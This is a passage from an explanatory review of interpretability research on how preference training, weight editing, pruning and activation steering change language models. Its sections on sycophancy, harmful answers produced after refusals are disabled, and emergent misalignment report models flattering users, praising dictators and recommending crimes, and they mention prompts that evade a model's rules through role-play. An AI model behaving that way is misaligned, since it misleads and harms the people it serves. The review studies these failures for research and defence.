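| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16% |

Elsewhere in the paper, Mistral's score after DPO is 0.221, which would make its share 18%. Either way, most of the improvement in every model must involve something else. Yang and colleagues also tried a stricter definition, counting only neurons whose word lists contained toxic words. GPT-2 had 59 of these, which reproduced about 20% of the effect. The other models had 3 to 14, which reproduced less than 2%.

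The toxic-neuron account therefore explains the larger models poorly, but it has some value for GPT-2. The 256 neurons are about 0.3% of GPT-2's total, yet they reproduce roughly 90 times as much of the effect as they would if every neuron contributed equally.

These percentages measure the effect of quieting the toxic neurons alone. As in the invented flattery case, a change can be necessary for an effect even if it is too weak to produce it alone. To test whether quieting the neurons is necessary, a researcher would return them to their original activity in the DPO-trained model. If GPT-2's toxicity then rose most of the way from 0.210 to 0.545, quieting them would be an essential part of the fix, even though it reproduces only a quarter of the improvement by itself.

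### Small shifts across the network

Yang and colleagues propose that DPO works through small shifts in the activity of neurons throughout the network. They measured each neuron's contribution to toxicity as its activity multiplied by how far its value vector points along the probe. After DPO, 52% to 58% of the neurons in each model contributed less and the rest contributed more, with the decreases outweighing the increases.

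They sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups. Activity can be slightly negative in these models, and a neuron with negative activity pushes against its own value vector, so each group has its own way of reducing toxicity:

- Neurons that point toward toxicity and have positive activity become less active.
- Neurons that point toward toxicity and have negative activity become more negative, so they push harder against it.
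- Neurons that point away from toxicity and have positive activity become more active.
- Neurons that point away from toxicity and have negative activity become less negative, so they push toward toxicity less.

In Llama, each group contains about a quarter of these neurons. In GPT-2, the two groups with negative activity contain 90% of them, and 87% of all neurons in the model have negative activity on average.

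Patching all four groups lowered toxicity to 0.139 in GPT-2, 0.278 in Llama, 0.260 in Gemma and 0.138 in Mistral. By the same calculation as before, these reductions are 121%, 85%, 94% and 117% of DPO's effect. Yang and colleagues take this to confirm that the four groups together account for the improvement.

### Why beating DPO doesn't explain it

A share of 121% is a warning sign, because part of a cause should not have a larger effect than the whole unless the rest works against it. That happened here because Yang and colleagues patched only neurons whose contribution to toxicity had fallen, leaving out those whose contribution had risen. Similarly, if a household spends $300 less in some categories and $250 more in others, its total spending falls by $50, but it would make little sense to say that the savings explain 600% of the change.

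Some of the patterns in the four groups also follow from how Yang and colleagues defined them. Any neuron points either toward or away from toxicity and has either positive or negative activity, so every model must have these four groups. The directions of the shifts follow too, because DPO hardly changes the value vectors. If a neuron points toward toxicity and contributes less to it than before, its activity must have fallen. Only the patching results really test the account.

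Even those results may not be specific to DPO's training on toxicity. Almost any retraining would shift the activity of many neurons, and by chance about half of the shifts would reduce the push toward toxicity. Copying only that half might make the text less toxic even if the training had nothing to do with toxicity. Yang and colleagues give some reason to worry about this, because they found almost no correlation between how a neuron's activity shifted and how far it pointed toward toxicity (at most 0.004 in any model) and describe the shifts as largely random.

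A researcher could check by training the same model with DPO on an unrelated preference, such as for shorter answers. They would then select the neurons whose contribution to toxicity happened to fall, and patch them into the original model. If toxicity dropped by a similar amount, the four groups would have worked mainly because of how the researchers chose them.

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, give a reason to doubt that the shifts are random. They too found that DPO's changes were small and spread out, but they were largest in the neurons that pointed most strongly toward or away from toxicity. A correlation can miss this pattern because large upward and downward shifts in strongly aligned neurons can average out to nearly zero. However, strongly aligned neurons might change more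 under any kind of training, so this result needs the same control with an unrelated preference.

Yang and colleagues also patched the neurons that had come to contribute more, which raised GPT-2's toxicity from 0.545 to 0.853. If the effects of neurons simply added up, the two patches together would lower toxicity by 0.406 − 0.308 = 0.098, far less than the 0.335 by which DPO lowers it. Part of the mismatch may come from damage, because the patch that raised toxicity also made GPT-2 much worse at predicting ordinary text. Some may also come from DPO's changes to other parts of the network. Patching every neuron at once would be a fairer test.

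In Mistral, about 70,800 neurons point toward toxicity and have positive activity. Patching all of them reproduced under 2% of DPO's effect, while patching the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced 16%. Either the neurons interact strongly, or a neuron's contribution along the probe poorly predicts its effect on the text. In both cases, adding up these contributions would misstate how much of DPO's effect each group of neurons produces.

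### Different routes to the same score

To check their understanding, Yang and colleagues built a substitute for DPO that needs no retraining. It changes the activity of 55% of the neurons by 1%, up or down depending on which way each neuron points. When they chose the neurons most aligned with the probe, GPT-2's toxicity score fell to 0.203 and Llama's to 0.241, almost exactly the same as after DPO. When they chose the neurons with the weakest activity instead, the scores were 0.111 for GPT-2 and 0.258 for Llama.

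This shows that many tiny shifts are enough to reduce toxicity, which makes the account of DPO more plausible. But two different ways of choosing the neurons both worked, so we can't tell from a good score which neurons DPO relied on. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues reduced toxicity with a different training method, which makes a model's internal activity on toxic text hard to distinguish from its activity on harmless text. This method changes the most toxic neurons much more than DPO does. In a small version of GPT-2, it lowered toxicity on one test to 0.096, compared with 0.151 for DPO.

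The same problem arises with activation steering. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) removed 85% to 96% of the numbers in vectors that steer a model toward or away from refusing requests, and the vectors kept most of their effect. All the numbers in the full vector had contributed to its effect, so someone who saw only that the reduced vector worked would misunderstand how the original worked.

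Side effects can help distinguish two ways of reducing toxicity. Yang and colleagues measured how closely each model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped with the real text. GPT-2's score was 0.193 originally and 0.195 after DPO, but 0.170 with all four groups patched. The patched model is therefore not equivalent to the DPO-trained one, despite being less toxic. One reason may be that the patch uses each neuron's average activity over all prompts, which doesn't reproduce how that activity varies from word to word. Repeating the patch with averages from the *original* model would show how much of the drop in toxicity comes from the averaging alone.

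A more demanding test would compare the two models prompt by prompt, because models with the same average toxicity can fail on entirely different prompts. DPO left GPT-2 with an average toxicity of 0.210, so some of the 1,199 prompts still produced toxic text. If the four groups explain how DPO works, the patched model should remain toxic on many of the same prompts.

### What a single toxic direction misses

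All these measurements of neurons depend on one probe direction per model, but toxic text comes in several kinds. Yang and colleagues extracted three directions from GPT-2's most toxic value vectors, corresponding to strong obscenities, milder insults and sexual words. Of all value vectors, 74.7% pointed toward at least one of these directions and away from another. After DPO, 74.3% of neurons contributed less along one direction and more along another.

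Yang and colleagues say they kept the single probe because this made it impossible to sort neurons into coherent groups. But 74.7% is also close to what chance would produce. The three directions are at right angles to each other, so a value vector unrelated to toxicity would be equally likely to point toward or away from each one, independently of the others. It would point toward some and away from others 75% of the time. For most neurons in GPT-2, then, "points toward toxicity" may mean little more than that a number close to zero happened to be positive.

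This makes the four groups a doubtful way to describe the change. A developer who said that DPO "activates anti-toxic neurons" would be describing neurons as anti-toxic when they may have no particular connection with toxicity. The change could still be widely distributed, since thousands of tiny effects can add up even if each neuron mostly does something else.

The single score has a similar limitation because it would average out any difference in how sexual words and insults respond to DPO. Scoring each kind of toxic text separately, then patching along each of the three directions, would show whether DPO has one mechanism or several.

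### Many neurons, one direction

Other researchers describe DPO as a simple shift along a few directions. In *D-STEER*, Raina and colleagues (2025) found that a single direction dominated DPO's effects in the upper layers, and concluded that DPO "teaches models how to act aligned, not what to believe". *Alignment may be localized*, a forum post about a small experiment, reports that the effects of preference training were concentrated in a small group of activations in the middle layers. Copying these activations into the original model shifted its answers toward the ones people prefer, and a simplified version that kept only a few directions worked nearly as well.

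These findings are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues, because one set describes individual neurons and the other describes the residual stream. The stream at a given layer contains the sum of what all earlier neurons have added. If 50,000 neurons each add a tiny amount in a similar direction, those small changes add up to one large shift in the stream. Lee and colleagues saw both in GPT-2, where small weight changes in many layers moved the stream consistently in one direction.

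The mathematics of DPO gives some support to the single-direction view, but less than it may seem. If two continuations differ only in the next word, the gap between their log-probabilities is

log π(y₊) − log π(y₋) = h·(e₊ − e₋)

Here *h* is the final activation, and e₊ and e₋ are the fixed output vectors of the two words. The most direct way to widen the gap is to move *h* along e₊ − e₋. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) point out in *MetaSteer* that this direction depends on the pair of words. For example, "cow" and "crap" give a different direction from "work" and "trash". A common direction for all examples requires a further approximation, so researchers have to establish it by experiment.

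By 2026, no single account had replaced Lee and colleagues' explanation. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still cites their finding that DPO bypasses the toxic parts of the network. It also reports that toxicity was distributed across layers, so its method for removing toxicity had to act on several of them. The best-supported claim is that DPO leaves much of the model's ability to write toxic text in place and changes when the model uses it. Researchers don't yet know which internal changes are necessary for this.

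### How much of a response comes from fine-tuning

A developer might also ask how much fine-tuning matters for one particular response. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, propose a measure called Tuning Contribution. It requires both the fine-tuned model and the model from before fine-tuning. At each layer, they split what the fine-tuned model adds to the residual stream into two parts:

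h_next = h + P + F

P is what the original layer would have added if given the same *h*, and F is the difference between that and what the fine-tuned layer really adds. They add up all the P's and all the F's across the layers at the last position in the prompt. If |P| and |F| are the sizes of these totals,

TuCo = |F| / (|P| + |F|).

With totals of 9 and 1, for example, TuCo is 10%. Nuti and colleagues found that in eight of nine models, a randomly chosen chat had a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen passage of ordinary web text at least 89% of the time, as one would expect if fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to chat. TuCo also tended to be lower on prompts that got past a model's safety training.

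To check that F affects behavior, they multiplied it by factors between 0.75 and 1.25 while the model ran. Increasing F by 25% made one version of Llama 2 agree 24% more with statements of Christian belief. *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning* (2026) uses the same kind of scaling on a model that handles images and text to study how fine-tuning makes the model overlook rare categories.

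A TuCo of 10% doesn't mean that fine-tuning caused 10% of the response. If the original model gave a toxic word a slightly higher probability than a harmless one, a tiny F could make the harmless word more likely. Even a large F could leave the toxic word more likely if it pointed in an irrelevant direction.

The split can also attribute an effect of fine-tuning to pretraining. Suppose Lee and colleagues are right that changes in early layers stop a toxic neuron in layer 19 from becoming active. DPO barely changed that neuron's own weights, so the original and fine-tuned versions of layer 19 would respond almost identically to the shifted stream. F would be close to zero there, and the neuron's inactivity would count as part of P, even though the neuron would have been active without DPO. Setting F to zero in one early layer at a time and measuring whether toxic text returns would give better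 evidence of where DPO's effect begins.

### A thin layer over retained abilities

Lee and colleagues' results fit the broader *superficial alignment hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, the long first stage of training on large amounts of text, and later training mostly teaches it which of them to use and in what style. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes this measurable using the length of the shortest program that gets good performance out of a given model. For mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions, a program of a few kilobytes could be enough to adapt a pretrained model, and less than one kilobyte could be enough after later training.

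A short program can still have a large effect, so "superficial" shouldn't suggest that the change is unimportant or easy to find. Yang and colleagues argue that because DPO spreads its effect thinly over thousands of neurons, a small disruption anywhere in the model could bring toxicity back. Their experiments don't establish this, and the change might equally be hard to undo because no small group of neurons is essential to it.

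*Represented but misread* tests the idea on judgments with a known right answer. For statements containing a negation, probes could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model, including those that had only been pretrained. Several of the pretrained-only models still answered badly, and later training corrected their answers. Training therefore changed how the models used information they already had. The weights responsible for the correction were in the middle layers, so the change was not confined to the output end of the network.

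The same work shows how such an explanation can help predict where a fix will fail. In one experiment, researchers added 2,000 correctly labeled examples to a model's fine-tuning data to teach it to judge whether a person or an AI had written a news text. The model got better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but it began to rate human chat messages as generally more AI-like than AI ones. A probe trained on news texts in the model before this fine-tuning ordered the chat messages in a similar way. Running that probe on chats would have given a developer reason to doubt the fix there before training began.

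## Finding where a fact or trait is stored, then editing it

Preference training changes weights throughout a network, and researchers then have to work out which changes mattered. A developer can instead start by locating the part of the model responsible for a fact or habit, then edit only that part. Research on editing facts shows why a successful edit doesn't prove that the developer found the right part.

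### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of activation patching called *causal tracing* to find where in the network this fact comes from. Like the earlier example with the Eiffel Tower, it takes three runs. Here, though, the second run keeps the same prompt and adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The noise obscures which landmark the prompt is about, so "Seattle" becomes less likely. The third run repeats the noisy one but restores the original activations at one layer and position. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored activations carried information about the fact.

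Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring just one location in the middle of the network, layer 15 at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery seemed to come from the *feed-forward* parts of the middle layers, which contain the neurons and process each position separately. Meng and colleagues proposed that these parts recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

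They tested the idea with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Each feed-forward part ends with a table of weights, W, that turns one list of numbers, k, into another, v = Wk. ROME treats this table as a memory in which k identifies the subject and v holds what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first averages the k's that the model produces for texts ending in "Space Needle", which gives k\*. It then searches for a list v\* that would make the model answer "Paris" while leaving its other ideas about the Space Needle alone. Finally, it changes the table:

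W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)·uᵀ / (uᵀk\*), where u = C⁻¹k\*

C records how the k's vary in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k\* cancels the fraction and gives exactly v\*, so the table now returns "Paris" for the Space Needle. For another subject, the output changes in proportion to uᵀk, which is small if that subject's k has little in common with k\*.

In a test on 7,500 facts, ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the question was paraphrased. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the old answer remained more likely than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name, where tracing had also found large effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

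However, they also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, a successful edit in one middle layer can't show which middle layer held the original fact.

### Where tracing points and where editing works

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing and editing also agree about individual facts. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights and 28 layers. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at different layers, then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

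(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here *p* is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raised it from 2% to 51% would score 0.5.

If ROME works by overwriting the stored fact, it should work better at layers where tracing finds more of that fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range researchers normally edit, yet editing within that range generally works.

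These figures slightly overstate the case against tracing. ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and more than 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation left to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Much of the variation was therefore left for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, a task that imitates causal tracing and has little practical use.

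Both sets of results can be true because tracing measures where activity carries information about a fact during a run, while editing measures where a change can alter the answer. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong addition at one layer can outweigh what several others contribute. An edit at that layer can therefore correct a mistake that came from other layers.

This greatly weakens the inference "we edited here and it worked, so it was stored here". Suppose edits succeed 99% of the time at layers that store the fact and 97% of the time at layers that don't. Somebody who thinks there is a 50% chance that a layer stores the fact, and then sees an edit succeed there, should raise that estimate only to

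0.99 / (0.99 + 0.97) = 50.5%.

A successful edit is good evidence of where a fact or trait is stored only if similar edits usually fail elsewhere. Researchers therefore need to test similar edits in other places, both random ones and ones chosen based on a rival theory.

### Retraining 3% of the neurons to reduce sycophancy

In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026, a different team from the one behind *Deep Ignorance*) applied the locate-then-edit approach to sycophancy in two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They used sparse autoencoders to break the activity of several layers into features and trained a linear probe on those features to recognize sycophantic answers. They then mapped the probe's weights back to the model's neurons and selected those with the largest weights, about 3% of the total. "Neurons" here means entries in the list of numbers that a feed-forward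 part reads and writes. They then fine-tuned the model on candid answers, changing only the weights attached to the selected neurons.

They did not report a run with randomly chosen neurons, but they did try one other way of selecting neurons, using a probe trained directly on the activations without an autoencoder. The largest weights of the two probes differed strongly. The table shows how often each model preferred the answer that agreed with the user on questions about language-processing research, philosophy and politics.

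| Model and topic | Original | Chosen with autoencoder | Chosen without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, language research | 91% | 50% | 50% |
| 2B, philosophy | 90% | 50% | 54% |
| 2B, politics | 50% | 80% | 86% |
| 9B, language research | 99% | 83% | 80% |
| 9B, philosophy | 99% | 61% | 70% |
| 9B, politics | 74% | 86% | 92% |

Both selections worked about equally well on the first two topics, and both made the models more sycophantic about politics, although O'Brien and colleagues write that sycophancy fell there too. On another set of tests, the rival selection did better in the 9B model on three of four measures. The effect claim holds on only some of the tests, and the results give little reason to think that the neurons chosen with the autoencoder are special. Perhaps most of the improvement comes from the candid training examples, and almost any 3% of the neurons could learn from them.

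O'Brien and colleagues also compared their method with one that retrains 48 attention heads, which barely changed these scores in either model. The attention heads were trained on different data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the location from that of the examples. To test the location alone, somebody would have to fine-tune a random 3% of the neurons on the same examples their method used, for the same amount of time. The smaller model's scores of 50% also need checking, because a model that picks between two answers at random would get the same score.

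### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested their chosen location much more thoroughly. They looked for weights that help a model write harmful answers once somebody has got past its refusals, and then set those weights to zero, which is called *pruning*. They gave each weight *w* the score

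w · (slope of the loss on harmful answers with respect to w).

Setting *w* to zero changes it by −w, so the loss should change by roughly minus the score. If a weight's score is strongly negative, removing it should make the model less likely to produce harmful answers. They pruned the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. This removed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion.

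The pruned models gave far fewer harmful answers, even when the researchers wrote the start of a compliant answer for them or disabled their ability to refuse. They kept most of their general abilities, with the largest losses in following instructions. Pruning weights chosen using only requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

Orgad and colleagues then tried pruning other weights. Pruning the next-highest-ranked weights did not reproduce the effect, and neither did pruning a random set that matched the original in weight sizes and in the number of weights from each part of the network. They also tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, but couldn't separate it from the model's other abilities. These controls show that not every small cut would have worked, and that the method doesn't find a removable set of weights for every ability.

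The paper's title still suggests more than the experiments establish. Orgad and colleagues say they showed that the weights are necessary but not sufficient, since a model with only those weights would collapse. When they also disabled refusals, the pruned models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text. Pruned models could still explain why a request was harmful, and fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored their ability to comply. The models therefore needed the pruned weights to produce the answers, but most of the underlying knowledge must have been elsewhere.

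A random control also can't rule out a second, carefully chosen set of weights that would work just as well. In a related experiment, two methods of choosing weights to disable refusals had similar effects, although the two sets overlapped by only 0.02%. Whether this suggests two separate locations for one behavior depends on how the overlap was measured, because one set was about 2,600 times larger than the other. If the figure is a share of the two sets combined, it could never exceed about 0.04%, and 0.02% would mean that about half of the smaller set lay inside the larger one. If it is a share of the smaller set, the two were almost entirely separate.

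Orgad and colleagues ran a similar test on emergent misalignment. Pruning certain weights before fine-tuning a model on bad medical, financial or sports advice made it less likely to become misaligned in other areas, though it still learned to give the bad advice. Pruning random weights or the weights behind harmful answers did not have this effect.

### Why one network can fit many explanations

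Another problem is that one set of results can fit several accounts of what the network computes. For example, an invented network with two neurons outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, a function known as XOR. Neuron *p* adds the inputs, neuron *q* squares that sum, and the output is 2*p* − *q*. Any output above 0.5 counts as 1.

| Inputs | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
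| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

To describe this in words, a researcher has to decide when each neuron counts as "on". Suppose *p* is on from 1 upward and *q* is on only at 4. Then *p* means "at least one input is 1", *q* means "both inputs are 1", and the network computes "p but not q". The researcher could instead say that *p* is on only at 2 and *q* is on from 1 upward. The neurons then swap meanings, and the network computes "q but not p". Both the first description and the second fit every row of the table.

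Patching can distinguish the two descriptions here. If we run the network on 0 and 1 but copy in the value of *p* from a run on 1 and 1, then *p* is 2, *q* is still 1, and the output is 3, which counts as 1. This fits *p* meaning "at least one", because *p* was already on and the output should stay at 1. The swapped description is wrong, because if *p* meant "both", the patch would have switched it on and the output should have fallen to 0.

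Several descriptions of a trained network may pass the patching test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to check every possible sub-network, and 85 sub-networks computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. These 85 had 45,543 consistent descriptions of the kind above, an average of about 536 each. The researchers also wrote down two algorithms that build XOR out of simpler logical steps, then searched for neurons that behaved like those steps under patching. Both algorithms passed the patching test perfectly, in a combined 159 different ways.

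Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in a different set of neurons as a separate explanation, so the 45,000 explanations are not 45,000 different strategies. But the two algorithms are conflicting accounts of how the network works, and both scored perfectly on the test, so it couldn't show which was right. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from sub-networks rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because the network had fewer neurons to spare for each function.

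Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that works for that purpose. For a developer explaining a fix, the choice between two explanations matters when they imply different behavior in untested situations, because at most one can be right about where the fix will fail.

The test becomes almost worthless if researchers can read the network's activity in any way they like. They usually assume that each step of an algorithm corresponds to certain directions in the activity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without this assumption, researchers can match any network to any algorithm for the same task, under fairly mild conditions. The main ones are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and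 can still lead to every possible output. A flexible enough translation between network and algorithm can then compute the answer itself and set the activity to whatever produces that answer.

Sutter and colleagues showed this with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". They used a flexible translation to match a simple algorithm for this task to language models with a score of 100%. The models had random weights and had never been trained, so the algorithm was in the translation rather than in the models.

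### A patch that works through an unused path

Restricting the translation to straight directions still leaves some problems. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three neurons. For an input *x*, their values are (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output therefore equals *x*, and all of it comes from the third neuron. The first neuron varies with *x* but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output if it weren't always 0.

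Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher copies in activity from a run with input 5. Patching the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Suppose the researcher instead patches along a direction that combines the first two neurons equally. The runs differ by 4 on the first neuron and 0 on the second, and the patch splits this difference, adding 2 to each. The activity becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produced this output by switching on the second neuron, which the network never uses, but a researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the first two neurons carry the input.

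Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Patching one direction in a feed-forward layer removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds. If the layer normally carried this information, patching the whole layer should have had at least as large an effect, but it slightly strengthened the preference. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the rest of the network, the effect of patching fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same check.

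They also showed that patching along a single direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style edit. This suggests that ROME could succeed at a layer that never stored the fact by opening a path that the model doesn't normally use.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), the developers of a method for finding such directions reject the word "illusion". When they removed the unread part from the toy network's third neuron, which everybody agrees produces the behavior, patching it had only 20% of its original effect, so the check would wrongly reject that neuron. They add that a network can have several valid descriptions, and that the GPT-2 evidence is weak because the patch changed the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share such a signal, so one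 component can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer.

The 20% figure depends on the direction's length. Removing the unread part shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues did not stretch it back to its original length before patching. If the direction is stretched back, the activity becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the third neuron passes the check. But the misleading direction passes too, because both directions point the same way once the unread part is removed. The check therefore can't settle the toy case under either method. The comparison with the whole layer in GPT-2 is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on this choice, though two real signals in the layer could still cancel each other out.

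Part of the disagreement is about what the patch is for. Either direction will do if a developer only wants to change the output, but claiming that a fix worked by changing how the model normally carries some information requires ruling out that it worked through the unused path.

### Making the test harder to pass

One defense is to limit the explanations in advance. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only straight directions, their algorithm came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and the score during training roughly followed how well the model did the task. With a flexible translation, the match was nearly perfect from the start of training. This is a good practical reason to prefer the restricted version, but that version assumes that networks represent information as straight directions, and researchers have found exceptions. Even the restricted version sometimes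 scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that it had learned part of the task.

Control models help show how much of a finding comes from the method itself. If the method finds the same algorithm in a network with random weights, finding it in the trained network is no evidence that training put it there. A similar control for the sycophancy fix would be to train the probe on shuffled labels and retrain the neurons it selects. If sycophancy fell just as far, the choice of neurons would not explain the improvement. Steering experiments can use random features for the same purpose.

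A developer's most useful defense is to predict what will happen on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible translation on names absent from its training data, it did badly, so its perfect scores had come partly from memorization. Orgad and colleagues ran a similar test across types of harm, and it succeeded: editing the weights found with one type also reduced others. The results for ROME are mixed. Its edits still work when the prompt is paraphrased, so they change more than the response to one sentence. But Meng and colleagues report that the edits work in only one direction. After an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, a separate edit is needed to change the model's answer when a prompt asks for Seattle's iconic landmark. A developer who had described the first edit as changing what the model believes about the Space Needle would have predicted that answer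 wrongly.

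## Steering persona features in misaligned models

Editing a layer's weights can change a fact that a model recalls even if that layer never stored the fact, so a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was stored. Activation steering has a similar limit. Researchers have found directions in a language model's activations that can be used to make a well-behaved model malicious or a malicious one well-behaved. These results alone don't show that training made the malicious model misbehave by changing its activity along the same direction.

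### From insecure code to praise for dictators

Much of this research builds on an experiment that Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by praising dictators and recommending crimes. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but only 6% on 48 questions they had pre-registered. A misalignment rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions were asked.

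According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational. The educational version is the more informative control because the code is nearly the same and only its apparent purpose differs. The model seems to learn something about the kind of author who would provide dangerous code without a warning. But Nadaf got a different result after fine-tuning a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on both datasets. After the educational code, 4.5% to 8.0% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% after the insecure code.

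### A feature for villains

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment. They first showed that training data other than code could produce it. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of incorrect advice about health, law or car maintenance also made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

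They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the activity in GPT-4o's middle layer, and narrowed the features down in three steps.

1. They ran the model from before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, and picked 1,000 features whose average activity had risen.
2. They steered the original model with each of these features and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
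3. They tuned the steering strength for each of the 40, allowing at most 10% of answers to become incoherent, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

In ordinary text, the strongest feature responds mostly to quotes from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The feature also responds to prompts meant to get around a model's rules by asking it to play an unrestricted character. Given one such prompt and one ordinary instruction, someone could use the feature's activity alone to pick out the rule-evading prompt 96% of the time. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm.

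A *persona feature* is one that represents a character with consistent traits. Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned many characters during pretraining, including bad ones. Activating a bad character makes incorrect advice more probable, so fine-tuning on such advice strengthens the character, and the model also picks up its other habits. Steering the original model with the toxic persona feature, without any training, lowered its loss on all the incorrect-advice datasets, which gives the proposal some direct support. Fine-tuning could therefore reduce the loss by activating the feature, although they describe how it does so as "unclear".

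The researchers found the features and measured their effects on the same 44 prompts, which could make the features look more important than they are. But when they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature still came 58th out of 2.1 million, so its high rank was not an accident of the test prompts. A more serious limit is that the ten features had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehavior matched the pattern produced by steering with any single feature.

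### Repair with about 120 examples

Wang and colleagues also repaired the model that had learned from insecure code. After they fine-tuned it for 35 more steps on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced misaligned answers to 0.5%. However, the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. A repaired model with a low misalignment score may also be conditionally misaligned, meaning that it gives misaligned answers only when a prompt resembles the bad training data.

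The toxic persona feature became less active as the good examples reduced misalignment. But after the repair with health advice, the feature's activity stayed above its original level even though misalignment had almost disappeared. A developer who says that the good examples turned the toxic persona back down may therefore not fully explain the repair.

A similar mismatch appeared when Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples. With 5% bad examples, the toxic persona feature was already more active, but none of the model's answers were misaligned. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature may affect behavior only above some level, or other changes may have to accompany it. Either way, its activity is a useful early warning but a poor measure of how badly the model will behave.

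### The same approach in four open models

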